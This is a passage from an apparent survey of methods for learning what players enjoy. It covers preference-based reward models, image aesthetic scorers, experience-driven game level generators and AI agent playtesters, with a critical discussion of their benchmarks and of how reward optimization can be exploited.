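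Khajah and colleagues also varied a hidden setting, in which the game slightly corrected the player's path. Changing the visible difficulty affected engagement only in combination with this hidden help. They suggest that players need to feel competent, and that they can credit themselves when they don't notice the help. A designer or program that varied only the visible settings would have missed this effect. The result also makes it less clear what the search should look for, since players might have enjoyed the game less if they had known about the help.

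Volunteered time is still a proxy for enjoyment, though a closer one than most behavioral measures because players give it freely. *Fast Game Content Adaptation Through Bayesian-based Player Modelling* itself predicts how well each player will perform to choose content of a suitable difficulty. Performance is easier to measure than engagement, but it may have little to do with how a player feels, as the tests on old Atari games showed.

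The same idea can reduce the number of playtests a designer needs. Zook, Fruchter and Riedl (2019), in *Automatic Playtesting for Game Parameter Tuning via Active Learning*, treat playtesting as active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it will learn most from. They built a space shooter that sends enemies in waves, and tested the method on two goals. The behavioral goal was for enemies to hit the player exactly six times per wave, and the program could change the size, speed and firing rate of the enemy bullets. The goal for feel was for players to prefer the latest ship controls to the previous ones, and the program could change how fast the ship accelerated and how soon it stopped drifting.

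For the first goal, 138 players supplied 991 waves. Choosing by upper confidence bound gave an average squared error of 203 after about 65 waves, while choosing at random still gave 239 after about 280. But more data didn't steadily help, since the error under the upper confidence bound had risen to 224 after about 280 waves.

The gain was smaller for the controls. With 100 comparisons, the best selection rule predicted players' preferences with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.763, against 0.720 for random selection. With 200 comparisons, the scores were 0.795 and 0.773. Zook and colleagues suspect that the answers were noisy because players disagree about controls and change their minds. They also analyzed only the 47 of 57 players who always answered "better" or "worse", which leaves out anyone who sometimes felt no difference.

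The second goal does concern the players' experience, but the program only picked from records of people playing randomly chosen versions, so the experiment didn't produce controls that new players then tried and liked. The study shows that careful selection can make a model of preferences more accurate for the same number of playtests, but it doesn't show how good the resulting game would be.

If 65 trials were enough for a game that takes ten minutes to judge, judging them all would take about 11 hours instead of 50. But this comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the program was adjusting only three numbers in a game that already existed. Zook and colleagues note that designs with more structure, such as the rules of a card game, would need different techniques. Bayesian optimization is therefore better suited to tuning an existing game, such as setting the gap between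 the pipes in Flappy Bird, than to inventing a new one.

### Getting more from each reaction

Researchers have also tried to learn more from each thing a person does. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, a trainer watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval. The program fits a model that predicts the trainer's approval from the situation and the action, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Because the model generalizes, the trainer doesn't have to react to every move, and the program can keep using the model after the trainer stops. Knox and Stone had people teach programs to play Tetris this way, so the trainers were judging how well the programs played, not whether they themselves were having fun. Larger reward models extend the same idea by replacing the person for most of the training.

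A signal of approval or disapproval carries little information. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) instead uses relative feedback, in which the trainer says how to improve an action, for example "more to the left". A model learns to predict these corrections and applies them while the program explores. For the same speedup, the method needed about a fifth as many labels as approval signals did in a simulated billiards game, and just over a tenth as many in a task where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without collisions.

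In most of these experiments, the trainer was a program that could already do the task. People gave feedback only in a final test on a real robot, and the experiments measured balls pocketed and goals reached, not enjoyment. Players may well find it easier to say "slower" than to rate a game 7 out of 10. But "more to the left" works because the trainer can see where the ball should go, while a bored Monopoly player may not know which rule to change.

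In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) combine four kinds of feedback: comparisons, ratings, demonstrations, and stops, where a supervisor interrupts a program that is doing badly. They assume that all four reflect one hidden reward, and give each kind its own formula for how likely a person is to respond in a particular way, given that reward. For ratings, the formula divides the hidden quality into bands that can differ in width, so the step from 3 to 4 can be larger than the step from 4 to 5. For stops, the chance of an interruption grows as mistakes accumulate, and the formula can give older mistakes less weight. The program then looks for the reward that best explains all the feedback, so developers don't have to decide by hand how much each kind should count.

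On standard control problems, learning from several kinds of feedback together worked better than learning from any one kind. But the feedback was simulated, and the tests measured how well the program did the task. All four kinds of simulated feedback came from one reward, whereas a player's responses may reflect different things. If someone keeps playing out of habit but gives the game a low rating, fitting one reward to both responses could produce a compromise that describes neither.

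Other researchers try to avoid asking people at all. *Hands-free Evolution of 3D-printable Objects via Eye Tracking* (2013) used people's eye movements to steer interactive evolution, so choosing took almost no effort. The method is meant to capture what people find appealing, but people also stare at things that are ugly or confusing.

A more recent approach uses brain signals. When someone sees a robot make a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a classifier to estimate the probability of this response, p, and used 1 − p as a reward, along with rewards for success and penalties for collisions. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it elsewhere without hitting other objects. Late in training,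 arms that learned with the brain-signal reward succeeded 39% of the time. Arms trained with only the success rewards and collision penalties almost never succeeded, while arms trained with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded 54% of the time.

As the simulated arm learned, the program replayed signals from an existing dataset in which 12 people had observed a real robot. Nobody watched the simulated arm itself. For most of the 12, the classifier was right 70% to 90% of the time, which was enough to help with a task that has a clear notion of error. Kim and colleagues measured success and the path the arm took, not whether anyone enjoyed watching it. The signal may also be a poor guide to enjoyment because it marks moments that violate a person's expectations, and good jokes and plot twists are meant to do that.

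## Learning a reward from people's comparisons

A reward model can keep scoring new outputs after people stop making comparisons, whereas interactive evolution and Bayesian optimization need new reactions from people throughout the search.

### From choices to scores

A reward model's training data contain no scores, only pairs of outputs and a record of which one a person picked. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output A has a hidden score r(A), and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

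P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. If two games have the same score, the gap is 0 and the model predicts that people will choose each one 50% of the time. With a gap of 1, it predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring game 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

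Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it tries to reduce the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The loss is 0.31 if the winner's score is already 1 point higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the loser's score is 1 point higher. Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. The push is larger for more surprising choices, because its size is the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice, which is 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 in these three cases.

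When people disagree about a pair, the pushes go in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people compare games A and B, and 73 pick A. At a gap of 1, there are 73 pushes of 0.27 toward A and 27 pushes of 0.73 toward B. These almost exactly cancel, so the gap settles at about 1, which predicts a 73% preference for A.

Developers want to score outputs that nobody has compared, so they use a neural network that computes the score from the output. For text, they often take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that produces a single number, according to the RLHF survey by Liu and colleagues.

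### What the score leaves out

Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the gaps between scores, so the predictions would stay the same. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can therefore reveal only differences in reward. This means the scores, like a ranking, can't show whether any of the games is good.

The data also don't record why someone made a choice. One player may pick a game for its controls and another for its music, but both choices look the same. If games with good controls also tend to have loud music, the model may learn to score loud music highly even if players chose those games for their controls. A system trained on the model's scores could then make its games louder without making them better to play.

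A single score also hides who prefers what. If half the players love A and hate B, while the other half feel the opposite, the gap between the two scores is 0, just as it would be if nobody could tell the games apart. Some patterns of taste don't fit on one scale. Suppose three players rank three games A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. The model fits these rankings best by giving all three games the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair.

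Finally, a choice reflects how someone felt at one moment. If they compare two pictures for a few seconds, the score can't show which one they would still like after a month on the wall.

### A backflip without a definition

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that comparisons can teach a behavior that people recognize but would struggle to specify. One example was teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A formula that rewards the right jump, rotation and landing is hard to write, but people can easily see which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

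Three processes ran at the same time. The robot practiced, and reinforcement learning adjusted its movements to raise the predicted reward. The program sent pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, to a person, who picked the better one, called the pair a tie or declined to compare them. The program also kept refitting the reward model to all the choices so far. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it.

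The reward model applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the total predicted reward for each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Without this assumption, one mistake on an easy pair would shift the scores a lot in the wrong direction.

The researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves, so the judges knew exactly what they wanted. People also largely agree about what a backflip looks like and can recognize one in two seconds, but they agree less about what is fun and need longer to judge it.

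### Building a score for pictures

People can compare pictures quickly, so researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of judgments about them. Many of the scorers trained on these judgments build on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, and an image and a caption that belong together get similar lists.

*LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes an early scorer that learned from people's ratings of how much they liked each image, from 1 to 10, instead of from comparisons. The data for its second version included 176,000 AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photos from a photography website. The scorer multiplies each number in CLIP's list for the image by a weight and adds up the results. It doesn't use the prompt, so a beautiful picture of a dog can score well when the user asked for a cat.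 More complex versions predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann and the team kept the simple one because they found the images it ranked highly more appealing. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained its first version on images with a predicted rating of at least 5.

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 136,892 comparisons of images for 8,878 prompts from real users. Raters first judged how well each image matched the prompt, whether it was free of errors such as extra legs, and whether it was harmless. They then ranked four to nine images per prompt, and a ranking of nine images without ties yields 36 pairs. When the criteria conflicted, the instructions usually put correctness and harmlessness above matching the prompt, so the score partly reflects these instructions as well as the raters' taste. The scorer combines the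 image and text using BLIP, a relative of CLIP, and a small network then produces the score. It predicted 65.1% of choices on 466 prompts kept out of training. Those choices came from raters who agreed more with the researchers, which may have made the task easier.

PickScore learned from people who were making pictures for themselves. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where users typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again. Users chose by what they wanted from the picture and had no other criteria to follow. The team used 583,747 of these choices from 4,375 users to adjust CLIP so that it rated preferred images as more similar to their prompts. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy on 500 test examples. Random guessing would have reached 56.8% because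 the test gave half credit when either the prediction or the user's answer was a tie.

HPSv2 also adjusts CLIP, but its data come from paid raters. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected 798,090 choices on images from nine generators and on real photos. The team told raters to consider both the image's quality and its match with the prompt, and to think about universal as well as personal appeal. HPSv2 reached 83.3% accuracy on its test set, but this figure is probably a little too high because the team chose some training settings by their accuracy on that same set.

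For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each new pair of images. They asked raters to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together, not just the match with the prompt. In two examples from the paper, raters took about 6 and 10 seconds on average. The team kept only the pairs with at least 95% confidence for training, then added comparisons from older datasets and from users of the image generator Midjourney, for about 1.5 million pairs in total.

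HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a much larger model that processes images and text, and predicts an uncertainty along with each score. It reached 76.9% accuracy on its own test set. The model's size mattered more than the uncertainty prediction, since a smaller version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%, while removing the uncertainty lowered accuracy only to 76.3%.

### What the accuracies mean

The table compares these results with how often people agreed with one another. For PickScore, the middle column shows how well other people predicted the users' choices. The last column comes from Ma and colleagues, who tested all five scorers on the same pairs.

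| Scorer | Accuracy on its own test set | Agreement between people | Accuracy on HPSv3's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | – | – | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 65.3% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 78.1% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 76.5% | 76.9% |

The accuracies in the first column aren't comparable, because some test sets contain much easier pairs. In HPSv2's test set, raters agreed 93% of the time when comparing an image from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with one from the weaker generator GLIDE, but only 65% of the time when the images came from two versions of Stable Diffusion. On ImageReward's test set, the HPSv2 model reached 65.7% accuracy, almost the same as the ImageReward model.

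A scorer that learns the majority's choice can also match people's choices more often than two people agree with each other, as in the earlier example of a 70% preference. HPSv2's 83.3% accuracy is higher than the 78.1% agreement between two individuals, but lower than the 85.0% agreement between an individual and the average ranking.

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's accuracy superhuman because it predicted 70.5% of the users' choices, while human experts predicted only 68.0%. These experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they had to guess which image a stranger had preferred without knowing what the stranger had in mind. The difference is also only about 12 of the 500 examples, which could easily be chance.

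HPSv3's figures look similar to each other, but the teams measured agreement differently. HPSv2's raters agreed 59.9% of the time, not 78.1%, by the measure that gives HPSv3's raters 76.5%. Despite these problems, the results suggest that a program can predict a person's quick choice between two pictures about as well as another person can.

### Why accurate predictions can be unsafe to optimize

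Held-out pairs usually come from the same generators and raters as the training pairs, so a good result shows only that the scorer works on familiar kinds of images. HPSv2's accuracy fell by 18 points on HPSv3's test set, which includes images from newer generators. Some of the drop is because the new pairs are harder, since HPSv3 also did worse on them than on HPSv2's test set (85.4%). But when Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3's larger model on HPSv2's comparisons alone, it reached only 66.6% on the new pairs, ten points less than with the full training data. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from HPSv2's training data.

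Optimization is a harder test, because a rare mistake can determine which output is chosen. Suppose that one image in 1,000 has a garish glow that people dislike but that adds 5 points to its score, and that all the other images score about the same. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs will include a glowing image, so getting all of those pairs wrong will lower the scorer's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if a developer generates 1,000 images and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that it will be a glowing image.

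Training can make such an image more common. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original system limits this only if it is large enough. With the penalty, training maximizes

average score − τ × drift,

where τ sets the size of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the system multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/τ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With τ = 1, glowing images would go from 0.1% of outputs to about 13%. With τ = 0.5, they would make up about 96%. The scorer and its test accuracy are the same in both cases.

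Light optimization can work well. When Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to pick the best images from sets of 9, 25 or 64, people preferred its picks to random ones 77% of the time on average. Training a generator directly on the score also helped, but repeated rounds of another training method with the same scorer made the pictures worse.

Christiano and colleagues saw a failure of this kind in the video game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps because people see the strange behavior and can pick something else. For a game meant to be fun, people would have to keep playing new versions as training changes the game, which is much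 of the work the reward model was supposed to save.

### Reward models from 2026

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fitted a separate reward to each person, using Pick-a-Pic's record of which user made each choice. It used the 631 users with the most comparisons and held out 50 of each person's choices to test the predictions. With separate rewards, users with opposite tastes no longer cancel each other out, but the data are still quick choices with no reasons given.

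Another change reduces the computation needed for scoring. Many image generators start with random noise and remove it in steps, working on a compressed version of the image. HPSv3 can only score a finished picture, so during training the system has to decompress the image first. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead turned an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, into a reward model that scores the compressed version directly. They trained it on about 800,000 comparisons from HPSv3's dataset. Because these generators work on noisy images, they added noise to both images in each pair, and treated people's choices as less certain the more noise they added.

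This model, DiNa-LRM, averaged 71.5% across four test sets, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3, but cut peak memory for a training step by about half. To check for reward hacking, the team trained a generator on DiNa-LRM's score and tracked the generator's PickScore, which the training did not use. Both scores rose over 150 steps. This is weaker evidence than asking people, because PickScore also learned from quick choices between pictures and may overrate the same flaws. In longer runs, the team saw reward hacking, including objects that didn't belong and changes in style.

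## Level generators rewarded for the feelings they should cause

Reward models for pictures learn from people's choices, without any theory of why people chose as they did. Some game researchers instead start with a feeling they want players to have, write a formula or fit a model for it, and use the result to train a program that builds game levels. This is an example of experience-driven content generation.

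### Koster's theory as a formula

Several of these formulas come from Raph Koster, a game designer who worked on Ultima Online and wrote *A Theory of Fun for Game Design*. Koster argues that the kind of fun that designers can use comes from mastering problems, and writes in the November 2025 essay *Game design is simple, actually* that "fun is basically about making progress on prediction". In one example, the player repeatedly clicks on a stick in the middle of the screen, which is dull for anyone who can use a mouse. If the stick jumps around and there is a time limit, the player has a skill to practice. If its position follows a pattern, the player can also work that out. The fun lasts until the stick becomes predictable. A good problem is therefore neither obvious nor baffling, and whether a problem is good depends on the player.

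Shu, Liu and Yannakakis (2021), in *Experience-Driven PCG via Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward for moderate novelty in Super Mario Bros. (PCG, or procedural content generation, means making game content by program.) Their generator builds an endless level one segment at a time. The fun reward compares each new segment with earlier ones and favors differences between 0.26 and 0.94 on the team's scale. The generator produced playable levels, but the only human players were three students who helped time the segments. Shu and colleagues noted that the rewards still needed testing on human players.

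Wang, Liu and Yannakakis (2022), in *The Fun Facets of Mario*, replaced this range with a target. They measure the difference D between two segments by counting how often each 2×2 pattern of tiles occurs in them. If the patterns occur equally often in both, D is 0. Each comparison with an earlier segment then gets the score

match = min(r, 1 − |D − g|/g),

where g is the ideal difference, set at 0.1, and r limits how much the comparison can add. The limit is 0.8 for the previous segment, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three before it, on the assumption that players' memory fades. The fun of a new segment is the sum of its four match scores divided by the sum of the four limits, which is 2.

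If the new segment differs from all four by exactly 0.1, its fun is 2/2 = 1, the maximum. If it has the same patterns as all four, every match score is 0 and so is its fun. If it differs from all four by 0.3, every match score is −1 and its fun is −4/2 = −2, so a very different segment scores lower than a repetitive one. A second version applies the same formula to the paths that a simulated player takes through the segments, with a target difference of 0.25.

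This formula leaves out most of Koster's theory. It doesn't track what the player already knows, so a tile pattern counts as equally new for a beginner and someone who has played Mario for thirty years. It also compares each segment only with the previous four. A generator could therefore get the maximum reward by repeating the same five segments forever, provided each differed from the others by about the right amount, even though any player would soon know all five by heart.

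### What the Mario generators built

Wang and colleagues trained a generator on both versions of the fun score, plus a penalty for unplayable segments. Its levels averaged 0.975 for tile patterns and 0.946 for paths, compared with 0.493 and 0.536 for random levels. When they rewarded only varied paths, the simulated player's routes varied but the levels looked monotonous.

Wang and colleagues also trained generators with three simulated players: a runner who heads for the exit, a killer who hunts enemies and a collector who gathers coins. The generator trained with the killer placed fewer enemies than the one trained with the runner, and the one trained with the collector placed fewer coins. They take this as confirmation of the moderate-novelty principle, because too many enemies make the killer's path vary too much. Placing fewer enemies was an easy way to keep the killer's paths similar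 enough, but a person who enjoys hunting enemies might well want more of them.

To check the formula without asking players, the team compared 1,000 random levels with 729 stretches of the original game. Most of the original stretches scored high on both versions of the formula, while the random levels' scores were scattered. But the team chose the target values after trying several on these same two sets of levels, so the check is not independent. Wang and colleagues concede that treating human-designed levels as the true standard of fun is a strong assumption.

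In *Fun as Moderate Divergence*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) later had more than 90 participants evaluate the fun formulas and the generators. Moderate variation in levels and in play was highly consistent with what participants found fun. But the generators trained to maximize these formulas only partly matched players' preferences, and only for some players.

### Learning excitement from players

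The alternative to a formula is an affect model, which predicts a feeling from what is happening to the user. Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021), in *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset*, collected data for such models from 124 people recruited online. Each person played nine short games (three racing games, three shooters and three platform games). After two minutes of each game, they watched a recording and used RankTrace, the unbounded scale described earlier, to mark how their arousal, or intensity of feeling, rose and fell. The dataset contains 1,116 videos, with game logs recorded about four times a second.

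In *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, Barthet, Branco and colleagues (2024) used the data for Solid Rally, one of the racing games, to build new racetracks. They divided each session into three-second windows and described each window by 29 features, such as the car's speed, the score and the distance to opponents. On a scale where each player's arousal ranges from 0 to 1, they labeled changes of more than 0.15 between consecutive windows as a rise (1) or a fall (0). They discarded the windows with smaller changes.

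To predict how a new moment will feel, the model finds the recorded moments with the most similar features and averages their labels, giving closer matches more weight. Suppose a rise in arousal is labelled 1 and a fall 0, and the three closest matches are a rise with weight 1, a rise with weight 0.5 and a fall with weight 0.5. The prediction is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so arousal is probably rising.

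Barthet and colleagues also grouped the players by their scores and arousal curves. Beginners drove poorly. The other two groups drove well, but "excited experts" grew steadily more excited, while "unexcited experts" lost interest after a sharp rise in arousal at the start. The researchers built an affect model for each group and a fourth from everyone's data.

### One track through the loop

Suppose the goal is a track on which a beginner's arousal keeps rising. The program takes a partial track from its archive, perhaps a straight and two curves, and adds one piece, such as a loop. A route-finding algorithm then closes the circuit with plain straights and curves. The program rejects the track if it runs into itself or if no route can close it.

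Next, a simple AI driver races three laps against three opponents. Every three seconds, the affect model compares what is happening with the beginners' recordings and predicts a rise or a fall. These predictions form the generated trace, and the reward is

R = −D(generated trace, target trace),

where D is the area between the two curves. If the target is 1 throughout and the first five predictions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. Counting each window as one unit wide, the area is 1.6 and the reward so far is −1.6. A perfect match would get 0.

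The program saves the new track if the archive has none with the same mix of pieces and the same length of closing route, or if the new track has a higher reward than the matching one. It then picks another saved track and repeats the process. Finally, it outputs the best track with ten chosen pieces.

Tracks built to raise arousal had more bridges and loops than tracks built to lower it, 5.1 against 3.8 on average, and fewer plain straights and curves. Barthet and colleagues note that the complex pieces also made the AI driver more likely to leave the road or crash, which can itself raise the predicted arousal. The driver accelerates constantly, even when stuck or approaching a sharp turn, and ignores the other cars, so some of the reward may have come from making a poor driver crash.

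### Which targets were hard for which players

Barthet and colleagues tried three targets: arousal that always rises, arousal that always falls, and arousal that rises, falls and rises again. They measured accuracy as the share of moments when the predicted direction matched the target. In each table cell, the first number is for the best random track and the second is for the best track from the loop just described.

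| Affect model | Always rising | Always falling | Rise, fall, rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 72% → 88% | 66% → 82% | 57% → 75% |
| Beginners | 58% → 79% | 77% → 96% | 72% → 88% |
| Excited experts | 51% → 76% | 89% → 98% | 57% → 75% |
| Unexcited experts | 90% → 97% | 36% → 53% | 64% → 73% |

The program beat random design in all twelve cases, but random design already did well on some targets. For unexcited experts, the best random track met the rising target 90% of the time. The hardest combination was the falling target for the same group, which even the best designs met only about half the time. A more conventional search, which bred tracks by combining and altering the best ones, was never more accurate than the program and was clearly worse in four cases.

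The results for experts are backwards. Excited experts had grown more excited throughout their real races, yet in the model their arousal was easy to lower and hard to raise. The opposite was true of unexcited experts. Barthet and colleagues point out that their driver was about as good as a beginner and couldn't reproduce how experts play, which would distort the predictions.

The 0.15 threshold may also have contributed. A curve that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 40 windows rises by only 0.025 per window, so the model would discard all of it. The data would keep an unexcited expert's sharp rise at the start but lose the slow decline that followed. The model could then learn that this group mostly gets more excited.

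### Nobody drove the tracks

No person drove any of the generated tracks. The affect model supplied both the reward and the test, so the accuracies measure how well the program satisfied that model. They don't show that anyone's arousal would follow the target.

There are two reasons to doubt that it would. All the recordings come from a single track layout, so the model had no examples of how people react to a different one. The players in *Crowd sourcing the aesthetics of platform games* (2013) compared 40 varied levels over 1,560 plays. The racetrack model also always predicts that arousal will rise or fall. But Melhart and colleagues found that arousal in Solid Rally stayed within 10% of its range in about three quarters of the three-second intervals, so the most common response on a real drive might be no noticeable change.

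A test with people would be fairly simple. Trovato et al. (2024) generated Mario levels meant to cause different amounts of surprise. Each of 393 participants played two levels and reported on the experience. Drivers could likewise try one track designed to excite them and one designed to calm them, without knowing which was which, and report on each.

Researchers have since worked on the simulated player. The *Affectively Framework* (2024) rewards game-playing programs for predicted arousal as well as score. *Stack more levels* (2026) trains simulated players on up to 50,000 levels from the 2021 Mario generator, then adjusts their behavior with human demonstrations. A simulated driver that behaves more like a person would make the simulated races more realistic, but it wouldn't correct an affect model trained on only one track.

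Two other recent papers test levels in ways that can miss the experience of playing them. In *PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward for a level generator from a short story, such as one in which the player must meet a bat before reaching a key. A route-finding algorithm then checks whether the player would meet the bat, which doesn't show whether the meeting is tense or dull. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) had 18 people compare pictures of levels without playing them, partly because playing takes longer.

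Even ratings from people who have played a level can reflect something other than the level itself. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) had people play human-made and generated levels of Super Mario Bros. and the puzzle game Sokoban. Players couldn't reliably tell which were which, but they rated the levels they believed to be human-made as more fun. Believing that a person designed a level may have made it more enjoyable, or players may have assumed that the levels they enjoyed were human-made.

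### Excitement and enjoyment

Even a perfect arousal model wouldn't measure fun. The theory behind AGAIN describes feelings on separate scales of pleasure, arousal and dominance (how much in control someone feels). The corpus has labels only for arousal, which previous research has linked to fun and flow but also to tension and frustration. A narrow win and a crash at the last corner might produce equally steep arousal curves.

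Instructions to players can explicitly separate arousal from enjoyment. In *The Invariant Ground Truth of Affect* (2022), 50 people played three of the AGAIN shooters and were told that arousal meant "the intensity of gameplay no matter whether you like the game or not". Some AGAIN players seem to have marked something closer to enjoyment anyway. Melhart and colleagues removed 69 sessions whose curves were too unlike the others, and found that most of the unusual curves tracked good and bad events, not high and low arousal. Removing them was right for a study of arousal, but it also discarded some of the data most relevant to whether players enjoyed themselves.

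*Modeling Player Experience in Super Mario Bros*, an earlier paper by Pedersen, Togelius and Yannakakis, used 480 game sessions to predict players' reports of fun, frustration and challenge separately. Designers can use these predictions to look for levels that are challenging but not frustrating, which a single arousal score can't identify.

Koster advises designers to build up to a peak, ease off for a while and then build again, rather than keep excitement constant. Of the three racetrack targets, the one that rises, falls and rises again is closest to this pattern, and it was the hardest to achieve with the model of all players. Koster also notes that fun often comes after an activity, as with a frightening climb. The climber's arousal curve would show the fear but not the satisfaction at the top.

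### Koster's doubts about measuring a good game

Koster (2018) would like computers to help identify good games, but doubts that they can without a model of the human player. *Depth and Design*, Koster's slides for a workshop that year, rejects complexity as a measure because many complex games aren't fun. It also rejects the number of possible positions, because some large games are boring, and the number of choices, because many choices are meaningless.

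Frank Lantz and colleagues offer a better candidate, defining a game's depth by how many successively better strategies a player can discover before mastering it. But Koster objects that this definition doesn't represent the moment when a strategy stops working and the player has to abandon it. It also leaves out games like rock-paper-scissors, where no strategy is best against all the others. Koster cites the designer Dan Cook's warning that a measure of depth without a "psychological filter" will pick out games that interest machines but not people.

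In the card game Set, players race to find three cards that are all the same or all different in each of four features, including color and shape. A computer can check every combination of the twelve cards on the table, so the game is trivial for it. People see some matches much more easily than others, so a good player can first take the ones that opponents are likely to notice. This strategy depends on the limits of human perception, which the rules don't describe.

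Players also change. Koster argues that designers can't keep making the kind of game they already know how to make, because players learn too and get bored with problems they have already solved. A fixed formula for fun would have the same weakness, because players would get better at predicting the next level as the generator built more levels to satisfy the formula.

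## Software that plays games and models that predict fun

Most of the generated levels in the previous section never reached a human player, because playtesting takes people's time. Software can stand in for the players. An agent, a program that acts on its own, can play the game and record what happened, or a model can use the game's rules, or a record of someone else's play, to predict what people will think of it.

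### Checking that a game works

In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI systems make browser games from short descriptions, then had agents play the games. The agents see only the screen and use the mouse and keyboard, as a person would. To check that agents could play at all, the team tested three agents and three people on about 120 levels from 20 simple games. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, passed 82% of the levels within 20 tries, and the people passed 92%. The agents did worst on platform games, where jumps need precise timing. The team left out action and shooting games because the agents' slow responses would have affected the results.

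Huang and colleagues then built PlaytestArena, a set of 200 game descriptions in eight genres. Five people experienced with games wrote the descriptions and 1,548 pass-or-fail criteria, between 5 and 17 for each game. One criterion is that enemies move toward the player. An agent that uses GPT-5.5 plays each finished game and decides which criteria the game meets.

Three people also played all 200 games and marked the same criteria without knowing the agent's verdicts. The agent agreed with people on 87.9% of the criteria, and people agreed with each other on 91.4%. After correcting for chance agreement, the two figures are closer, at 0.66 and 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team also inspected 50 of the agent's sessions and found that it had understood the game and played it properly in 46. Its mistakes included missing a small, faint button and concluding that the game couldn't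 start.

People and agents agree so well partly because the criteria exclude judgments of quality. The experts accepted "the spawn rate increases each wave", which means that enemies appear faster and faster, but rejected "the difficulty curve feels right". This makes the criteria easy to check, but they don't test enjoyment, so a game could meet all of them and still bore every player.

*GameAnything* (2026) reports a similar result for another automated evaluator. On 40 games, the evaluator's scores correlated at 0.87 with human scores, and it ranked the six models that made the games in the same order as people did. But the people used the same rubrics and evidence from play as the evaluator. The result is therefore good evidence that software can apply a rubric much as people do, but it doesn't show whether the rubric captures what players enjoy.

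### Letting an agent guide the revisions

Huang and colleagues also used agents to improve games, with a system called Play2Code. A coding agent writes the game and a short guide to its goal and controls. A second agent, the playtester, plays the game without access to the code or the criteria, then summarizes what happened and suggests fixes. If enemies stand still when they should patrol, for example, the playtester might suggest checking the code that starts the patrol. The coding agent decides which fixes to make, and the playtester tries the new version. The loop ends when the playtester is confident that the game works as described, or after five rounds.

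The table compares Play2Code with two other methods. The pass rates are averages over three language models, and the costs are estimates for GPT-5.4.

| Method | Criteria passed | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| Write the game in one attempt | 29.7% | $5 |
| OpenGame: write, run and inspect the game, but don't play it | 52.2% | $12 |
| Play2Code: write, play and revise the game | 66.8% | $17 |

Play2Code's agents keep notes on earlier rounds and earlier games as well as playing, so playing accounts for only part of the difference between Play2Code and OpenGame. A cleaner test kept the notes but removed the playtester, so the coding agent had to look for faults by rereading its own code. With GPT-5.4, the pass rate fell from 72.3% to 58.7%. Playing the game therefore exposes many faults that are hard to find in the code, such as a button that doesn't respond or a victory that never registers.

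For 50 of the games, the team replaced the playtesting agent with graduate students, who played each version and wrote their own lists of fixes. Games revised with the students' feedback passed more criteria in every round than those revised with the agent's. The gap was small in the early rounds but grew later, when the students were still finding subtle faults that the agent missed. The 50 games were all ones that the agent's feedback had improved by 10 to 15 percentage points, so the comparison leaves out those it had helped least and most.

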